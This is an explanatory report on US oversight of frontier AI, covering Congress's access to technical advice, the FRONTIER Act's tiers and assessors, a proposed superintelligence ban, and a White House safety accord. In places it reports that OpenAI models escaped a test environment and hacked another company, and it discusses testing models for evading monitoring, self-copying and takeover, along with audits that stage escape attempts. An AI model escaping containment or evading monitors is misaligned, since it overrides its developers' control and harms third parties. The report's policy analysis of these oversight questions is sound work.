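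Congress once had more help with technical questions. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and other specialists studied them for its committees. In 1984 the office published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. Carter had access to classified information about the Reagan administration's plans to shoot down missiles from space, and he concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. His paper gave Congress an independent judgement on a secret programme without publishing its secrets. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had three outside experts review it and then stood by it.

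The office closed in 1995, when Congress stopped funding it as part of a drive to cut its own spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of the office's work and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also has analysts who follow AI. They can explain a policy or find gaps in it, as the July note did, but they don't test models. GAO can demand records from most agencies, but intelligence agencies have often resisted, so it could have trouble getting records about a threshold set by the NSA.

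Congress depends heavily on the companies for technical advice. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which rules he would write for AI. Altman suggested a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits, and Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency. The question was partly a joke, and one exchange can't show how well members understand AI. But a senator who asks a chief executive to propose rules for his own industry has few ways of telling whether the answer is self-serving.

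A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that lawmakers lacked "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." That is an exaggeration, since developers publish long reports on their models and anyone can use most of those models. The claim is closer to the truth for unreleased models and for tests that only the government and the developer have seen. According to Gizmodo, officials also reportedly told Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Those reports gave members of Congress test results from a source other than the developer.

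Independent experts can fill much of this gap when they have access. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity and published their own account on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, as Protect Democracy noted in its lawsuit. A member of Congress who couldn't read the models' code could learn from this account what had happened and which safeguards had failed. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and Congress can't count on every developer to invite outside investigators.

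### Whether there is a settled criterion

The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggested in August that critics of the secrecy were worried about the wrong thing, because the government had nothing definite to hide yet. It compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe. In the columnist's view, the scheme mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming, and nobody should expect it to certify that a model is safe.

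There is some evidence for this. The framework reportedly leaves its main terms undefined, and at seven pages it has little room for technical detail. The Brennan Center also pointed out that the restrictions on Anthropic came only ten days after Trump signed the order, before the agencies could have put the order's classified testing process in place. So Commerce can't have used the finished threshold that the order called for when it acted in June.

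But the order required officials to set a threshold by 1 August, and they have since reviewed at least one model, OpenAI's Astra. They must have had some way of deciding when to review a model, even if they only judged each case individually. The government's index also uses the term "a covered model" in describing messages that began in June, but officials wrote the index in October and may have applied the term in hindsight.

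If the criterion is still unsettled, a subpoena would give Congress a vague document or none at all. Members would then know to press the agencies to write a definition, perhaps with a deadline and an interim threshold like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The secrecy makes it hard for members to find out whether officials have decided what makes a model dangerous, because officials can refuse to discuss it in the same words either way.

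### How Congress oversees drugs, aircraft and weapons

Members of Congress don't need to be able to test a model themselves. They oversee the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, though few of them could read a clinical trial report or design a wing.

Drug regulation shows how Congress and the public can check an agency's technical decisions. By law, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on what that means. Panels of outside experts often discuss important applications in public. In November 2020 one of these panels advised against accepting the evidence for Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but the FDA approved it the following June. Two House committees investigated, and their staff reported in 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities." The investigators could check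 the FDA's actions against its own procedures and the advice it had received, without having to work out for themselves whether the drug slowed the disease.

In aviation, a House committee investigated two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. It combined published certification rules with internal documents to show where Boeing and its regulator had gone wrong.

Weapons are a closer comparison, because much about them is secret. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major weapon's cost per unit rises 15 percent above its current baseline. At 25 percent, the Pentagon must justify the programme or end it. A member of Congress can see that a $100 million aircraft now costs $125 million without understanding its radar. In 1983, Congress also created a Pentagon office to oversee realistic tests of new weapons and report the results to Congress every year.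 Some details are classified, but committees can see them.

In all three fields, members of Congress know what the agency is supposed to do, and someone other than the officials making the decision can tell them whether the agency has done it. Neither condition clearly holds for the federal review of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to have federally funded research centres check the NSA's evaluations would help with the second condition, but members still wouldn't learn the threshold unless the centres could also report it to Congress.

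The comparison with drugs and aircraft is limited because their regulators have learned a great deal from past failures and can eventually tell from crashes and side effects when a standard is too weak. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a bad threshold could go unnoticed for years. That makes it more important for outsiders to be able to examine the threshold itself.

California's debate over SB 1047 suggests that publishing a standard can also make up for some gaps in legislators' knowledge. The bill's author misdescribed parts of the bill at a hearing, and early drafts contained basic errors. But committee staff, trade associations and advocacy groups could read the text, and they found many of its faults before the final vote. If a threshold were secret, only a few people at the NSA could look for its faults.

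### Which tools need a published criterion

Congress has several ways to oversee an agency, and secrecy affects them differently.

| Tool | What Congress can do without the criterion | What it needs the criterion for |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Ask who made a decision, when, and under which law | Show that a decision departed from the criterion |
| Subpoenas | Demand the document that contains the criterion | Judge whether officials followed it |
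| Audits | Count reviews and measure delays | Check whether similar models got similar treatment |
| Funding | Withhold money until the agencies explain themselves | Decide how much testing the agencies need to do |
| Review of agency rules | Very little | Decide whether to cancel the rule |

Suppose the NSA tests two models on the same ten simulated attacks. One succeeds in seven and the other in six, and officials treat only the first as covered. That is correct if the threshold is seven, but if it is five, they have wrongly left out the second model, either by mistake or as a favour. An auditor who knows the scores but not the threshold can't tell which happened. Auditors therefore need to know the threshold, but it doesn't have to be published, since an auditor with a security clearance could check the decisions against a secret one.

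Public hearings depend more on published criteria than closed hearings do. A member can ask at a closed hearing why an official departed from a classified threshold, but at a public hearing the official can refuse to discuss it, and voters learn only that there was a disagreement.

Secrecy weakens Congress's review of agency rules more than its other tools. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a joint resolution that the president may veto. The act covers many policy statements and guidance documents as well as formal regulations, but not rules aimed at a particular company, so it probably didn't apply to Commerce's letter to Anthropic. It might apply to the framework, although the administration could argue that a voluntary scheme doesn't change anyone's rights. Members often ask GAO to decide whether a document counts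 as a rule, which would be hard if GAO couldn't read the document.

Congress's power over funding doesn't depend on publication. Congress could refuse to pay for the reviews, or to extend GOLD EAGLE's legal protections, until committees received the relevant documents. But members who think the reviews are useful would have to threaten to stop them. This approach also needs a majority, as a subpoena usually does. A 1928 law gives members in the minority a narrower option, letting any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, or any seven members of the House oversight committee, request information from an agency. Courts haven't settled whether they can enforce such a request.

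A closed briefing would let senators check the NSA's decisions, but it would help them much less in writing legislation. A senator who learned the threshold that way couldn't write it into a bill, ask outside experts whether it was too high or explain to voters why she wanted to change it.

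## Bills in Congress: the FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Two more members from each party joined them, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Government-licensed private organisations would judge whether the largest companies manage that risk well enough. The Commerce Department could suspend a model in an emergency.

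The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Congress had passed neither by early December.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and adds two tests of company size.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
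|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with Commerce; hire an auditor every year |
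| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates. Companies would recalculate them on the first day of each month, so a developer could anticipate reaching a new tier. It would have at least 90 days to comply after reaching one. None of these tests measures what a model can do, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill's duties as depending on a model's capabilities.

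The June draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Like the state laws' test, that threshold excludes companies that rely on investors' money. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of them, because its middle tier requires only $50 million in revenue over three years.

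A lab that sells nothing would still escape the upper tiers, because a company has to meet both tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses one such lab, SSI, which is worth $32 billion. The outcome for a lab like that might depend on whether its bank interest counts as "gross revenues," which the bill doesn't define. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion in cash earns $80 million a year.

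The spending test also leaves room for interpretation. It counts any amount "attributable to" developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, even if the company treats it as a long-term investment in its accounts. Suppose a company builds a $15 billion data centre and uses it partly for training and partly for answering customers. If training accounts for 60 percent of the use, the company has spent $9 billion and falls below the top tier's spending threshold. At 70 percent, it has spent $10.5 billion and meets it. This matters only to companies near a threshold, and Commerce could probably settle it with a page of guidance.

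### Regulating companies in place of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that frontier-AI law should regulate companies rather than models. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its parameters and what it lets unreleased models do. A law that applied only at release, for example, would have missed the models that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026. A company would also find it harder to stay under a threshold based on its total spending than one based on the compute of a single training run, and it knows its spending from its accounts.

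Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, stresses that spending tests do not affect start-ups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, he says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

The approach works badly when a small company makes or obtains a capable model. Copying a capability requires much less spending than reaching it first, and a small company can do it by distilling a leading model, fine-tuning an open-weight one or stealing a model's parameters. Defenders can answer that a large company will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so the law will apply when people know least about it. That is a good reason to make large companies publish and submit to inspection, but those requirements give no protection once the capability has spread.

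The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach. A company's spending counts only once it has started training a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that spent $20 billion on many efficient models below that threshold would have no duties. A large developer's framework also has to cover only its frontier models.

Commerce could do little about this, because section 3(f) allows it to raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same section requires officials to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Such advances usually make models dangerous at lower amounts of compute. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's largest, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law.

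### What the private assessors would judge

Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. As in Illinois, a company with a weak framework would pass if it followed it. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an "independent verification organization" (IVO), which would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

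The IVO would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A company meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In the simplest version, an assessor would compare the expected benefit with the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of a catastrophe × damage

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

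The bill also leaves open whose benefits count, over how many years, and how to put a value on deaths. A popular model has larger benefits, so it could pass with a level of risk that would make a model with few users fail. This standard is about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047, though it does specify that an assessor must weigh risks against benefits.

An IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended changes, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

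A developer that ignored these steps could owe up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't plainly require developers to make the changes an IVO recommends, or to hold back a model that fails the assessment. Commerce might be able to add such a duty, since its regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," though that phrase could refer to developers or to the IVOs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model. It is right about the release decision but only partly right about the analysis, because a licensed assessor would do that for very large developers, which could still release the model anyway. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe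 is imminent.

### Where the vague standard would get its content

The bill divides decisions among Congress, the Commerce Department, developers and assessors.

| Question | Who decides | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and companies are covered? | Congress | Compute, revenue and spending figures, which Commerce may raise |
| How large is a catastrophe? | Congress | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
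| What must a framework contain? | Commerce | Nine subjects, with minimum requirements due within 180 days |
| Which changes to a model require a new report? | Commerce | Criteria for a "substantial modification," due within 180 days |
| Which capabilities are too dangerous? | The developer | Risk thresholds in its own framework |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risk? | The IVO | The cost-benefit standard, applied with methods that Commerce has approved |
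| Is a catastrophic risk imminent? | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding with reasons |

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods. Commerce could approve the plan only if every part was adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk. In Kaplow's terms, the standard would therefore have some content before a company had to meet it, and a developer could ask an IVO which tests it uses. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to writing technical standards into a statute, because IVOs can update their tests without a vote in Congress.

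But two licensed IVOs could use different tests, and each developer would choose its own IVO, so it would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring Commerce to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix. IVOs would otherwise have little to fear from being lenient, since they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

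Much depends on the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations and seek public comment on them.

### Whether enough assessors would qualify

An IVO would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry. It is hard to meet both requirements, because many people who have tested frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or been paid to test their products. The bill helps a little by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but the subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

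The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. Very large developers would not need one until a year after Commerce first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement." The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out of the market.

This protects developers if nobody qualifies, but it also means the bill's strictest check might never begin. It protects them less if only one or two organisations qualify. A single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and the bill doesn't specify what a company should do if all the licensed assessors are full.

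### The emergency power

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The power would cover models a company is still training or uses only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if there was no time to give any. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

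Howard Lutnick gave no reasons in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Under section 8, he would have had to describe the circumstances that created the risk, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would satisfy him. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to show its evidence.

A court still couldn't have helped in time. Except on constitutional grounds, judges could review a provisional order only after a final order, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

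The bill's central term, "imminent catastrophic risk," is also weaker than it sounds. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe is years away, so the Secretary could act against any model that poses a material risk today. The sponsors probably meant something narrower and should write that into the definition.

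Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still send a letter like Lutnick's by citing a different ground, such as keeping technology from China, or by giving no ground at all, as Lutnick did. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

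### What would happen to state laws

For three years, the June draft would have pre-empted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought such sweeping pre-emption made the draft harmful overall. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter."

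Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption clause in July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the new version for having no end date. State legislators may have trouble keeping track of the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, attacked the bill's three-year pre-emption on 1 December, months after the sponsors had dropped that limit.

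It is unclear whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive. Under the clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests it would override existing laws. But it applies only to "new" obligations, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. Trahan's office had said the June draft would federalise all three laws.

The clause also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require the maker of a smaller but dangerous model to publish a safety plan, even though federal law wouldn't require one either. The three areas don't include bans on release, so a state could perhaps still enact one, as in the strictest part of SB 1047, even though it could no longer require a report.

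Another problem is that the bill's pre-emption of state laws takes effect immediately. If it had become law on 1 March 2027, states would have lost their powers that day. Commerce would have had until 28 August to set up incident reporting, and large developers until March 2028 to publish frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stand until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

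Obernolte and Trahan argue for a national law mainly because AI's risks "don't stop at state lines," as they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Industry also cites the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is also a poor argument for this bill, which would leave most of those 131 laws in place. The state frontier laws are few and nearly identical, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape them.

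On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. A state law might cover more models than the federal one, starting at 10^25 operations, but do less about each by requiring only a one-page notice. A court would probably have to compare the two laws duty by duty, and developers would again have to follow several sets of rules.

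### Models A, B and C under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose that, over the past 36 months, A's developer had $30 billion in revenue and spent $40 billion on AI development. A is above the compute threshold, so its developer is a very large frontier developer, subject to every duty in the bill. If the developer's revenue had been $4.9 billion, it would be in the middle tier and need no IVO, even though A would be just as dangerous.

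Model B's maker had $20 million in revenue and spent $100 million. B is far below the compute threshold, so it isn't a frontier model, and its maker has no duties and would have none even with $10 billion in revenue. If A's developer had made B, the framework still wouldn't have to cover B.

The company behind C had $8 billion in revenue and spent $3 billion, which would put it in the middle tier if it is a frontier developer. As under the Illinois law, it is unclear whether the company is one, because the bill covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold but doesn't specify whose computing power counts. The company might have to publish a framework, register and pay for annual audits, or might not have to do any of these.

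An emergency order against A would also apply to models made by modifying A's parameters, including C. It would apply to distilled models only if they were developed after the order, so it would not apply to B. The order would bind an outside company only if that company knew of the order and acted together with A's developer.

The Secretary couldn't issue a separate emergency order against B, because that power covers only frontier models. But section 8 wouldn't protect B's maker either. Commerce could still try to restrict B with an is-informed letter that gave no reasons, so the smallest of the three companies would have the least warning and the fewest rights.

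### Rival proposals and their status in December 2026

The June draft moved forward in parts after its authors split it up. In July the House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

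Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte. She is reworking the bill, and he hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her outline would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which addresses Fathom's main criticism, and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. She had not released the full text by late November.

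Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a National AI Charter Act, still a framework, that would regulate companies much more heavily. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a federal charter, which they would renew every ten years. A company valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Valuation is easy to check for a company with publicly traded shares, but a private company's valuation depends on what investors last paid, so a start-up could cross the threshold by raising money before it had trained a model. High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in government facilities before release, so developers would need to know which systems count as high-risk.

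| Proposal | What makes a company or model covered | Who sets the line |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Training a frontier model; more than $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Congress; Commerce may raise it |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an AI company; a valuation of $1 billion for approval by Congress | Congress, but investors determine the valuation |

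Other members want the government to have more direct control. Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed government review of models. The AI Kill Switch Act is one of the shutdown proposals that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes as gaining support in both parties. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and may hold out for stricter rules than Trahan negotiated with Obernolte. But their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which is hard to reconcile with a federal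 floor that every state can add to.

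## Superintelligence as a legal category: a proposed ban and a White House accord

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would go much further than the FRONTIER Act. "Superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Later that month President Trump told federal agencies to use the word for all AI, and it also appeared in the title of a safety accord that he signed with six technology companies. In November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

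| Where the word appears | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed ban | AI that matches people in many fields, or could disempower humanity | Prison terms and the "corporate death penalty", if Congress passes it |
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence | Changes agencies' wording |
| The White House accord | Nothing by itself, since the word is only in the title | None directly; the accord is voluntary |
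| OpenAI's proposal | AI that is smarter than people, by a margin to be agreed | None yet |

### What would count as superintelligence under the ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks," or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity," for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

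To apply the first part, a tester would have to know which humans to compare the model with and how many tasks make a broad range. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks from 20 occupations, and does better than the average worker on 80 of them but better than the best specialist on only 30. It would look superintelligent when compared with average workers but not with specialists.

Even if both questions were settled, the tests would be hard to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. To apply the ban, testers would need reliable scores in many other fields as well.

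No one could safely test the second part directly. Testers could check whether a model can hack into networks, evade monitoring or copy itself to other computers, but a model that can do each of these might still be unable to combine them into a takeover. Its success would also depend on how well governments defend themselves, which can change while the model stays the same. "Undermining" the government is a vaguer and perhaps much lower bar than overthrowing it.

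The ban covers development as well as deployment, so a developer would need to predict before training whether its model would fall under the ban, and could not wait to test the finished model. The prison terms make the ban more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, since US courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly to criminal laws than to business regulation.

A broad definition is defensible because the sponsors want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence even once, and a precise limit would tempt developers to train right up to it. The new federal agency they propose could turn the definition into tests, and companies would have to pause "advanced AI development" until it had written clear rules. But the summary doesn't define "advanced" either, so in the first months the meaning of that word would matter more to developers than the meaning of "superintelligence".

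The sponsors have described the ban inconsistently. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* applies it to systems that "surpass human intelligence," which would exclude a model that only matches people. It also lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands as ones the bill would ban, but under the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

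Reporters disagreed about whether Sanders had introduced a bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that he had, but his office called the legislation "forthcoming." In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among bills announced but not formally introduced. The statutory wording, which would decide most of these questions, wasn't available then.

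### The order that renamed AI

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties. For now, the new term has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law.

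That definition is very broad. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises it as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An email spam filter would seem to qualify, so an agency would report it as "Super Intelligence", although AI researchers wouldn't call it that and the Sanders bill wouldn't cover it.

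The order couldn't widen the proposed ban, because a statute that defines its own terms doesn't depend on how agencies use them. The main risk is that people will misunderstand official documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that never mentions AI may be using the new name for it. A company that searches new federal notices for "artificial intelligence" could miss the ones that apply to it. Although Trump had called people who use the old term "the enemy," Giella reported in early December that some agencies still used it.

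The order's request for a new statutory definition could matter more. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one, which made the proposal due in late November. The order doesn't specify whether the White House will publish it. Only Congress can adopt the new definition, but Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower one could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current definition. If Congress limited the term to frontier models, for example, a law written for all AI might no longer cover simpler software. Legislators would have to check each affected statute separately.

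### What six companies promised

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the naming order. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for his AI company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

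The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

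The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

The accord gives few details, as Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes, and uses "superintelligence" only in its title. Its text says that every company "training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers, but sets no threshold for a frontier model. It isn't clear whether using such a model only internally counts as "deploying" it. Two companies could also keep the same promise in very different ways, because the accord doesn't specify how capable a model may become before the controls must change, how reliably they must detect misbehaviour, or how independent an auditor must be from the company that pays it.

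Trump called the accord "morally binding." It isn't legally enforceable, but Arnold & Porter expect it to have some indirect legal effects. Regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and a listed company that broke one might have misled its investors. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and a court deciding whether another developer took reasonable care might consider what the six signatories agreed to do. A company that never signed could therefore be held to a duty whose main terms the signatories left undefined. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text refers to eventually turning the steps into law.

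### What an auditor can check before there are standards

On 3 December, White House officials and the six companies set dates for the first steps, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

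An auditor who starts work on 1 January will therefore have no agreed minimum to audit against for up to a month, but can still list the existing controls, read the logs of past incidents and interview the people who respond to alarms. The auditor can also stage a test in which an AI agent tries to leave its permitted network, and time how long the company takes to notice. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover this summer's breach. If the company takes six hours to notice the staged attempt, the auditor can report that number but can't say whether it is acceptable.

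The auditor can also compare a company's practice with promises it has already made. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which the auditor can use even before the accord's own standards exist.

One advantage of starting the audit first is that the findings could show the company where its standards need to be strict. But they could also show it which standards it already meets, so a company whose monitoring catches 70 percent of staged escapes might set its minimum at 65 percent. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, although the accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on common standards.

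The terms of the auditor's contract may matter as much as the standards, and the companies will probably settle those terms in December. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, an auditor could publish a report that looked complete, and outsiders would not know how much was missing.

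### Perplexity as a limit

None of these measures sets a numerical limit on a model's intelligence, but OpenAI has proposed a way to set one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

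Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't trained on, one token at a time, and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities for a passage of n tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

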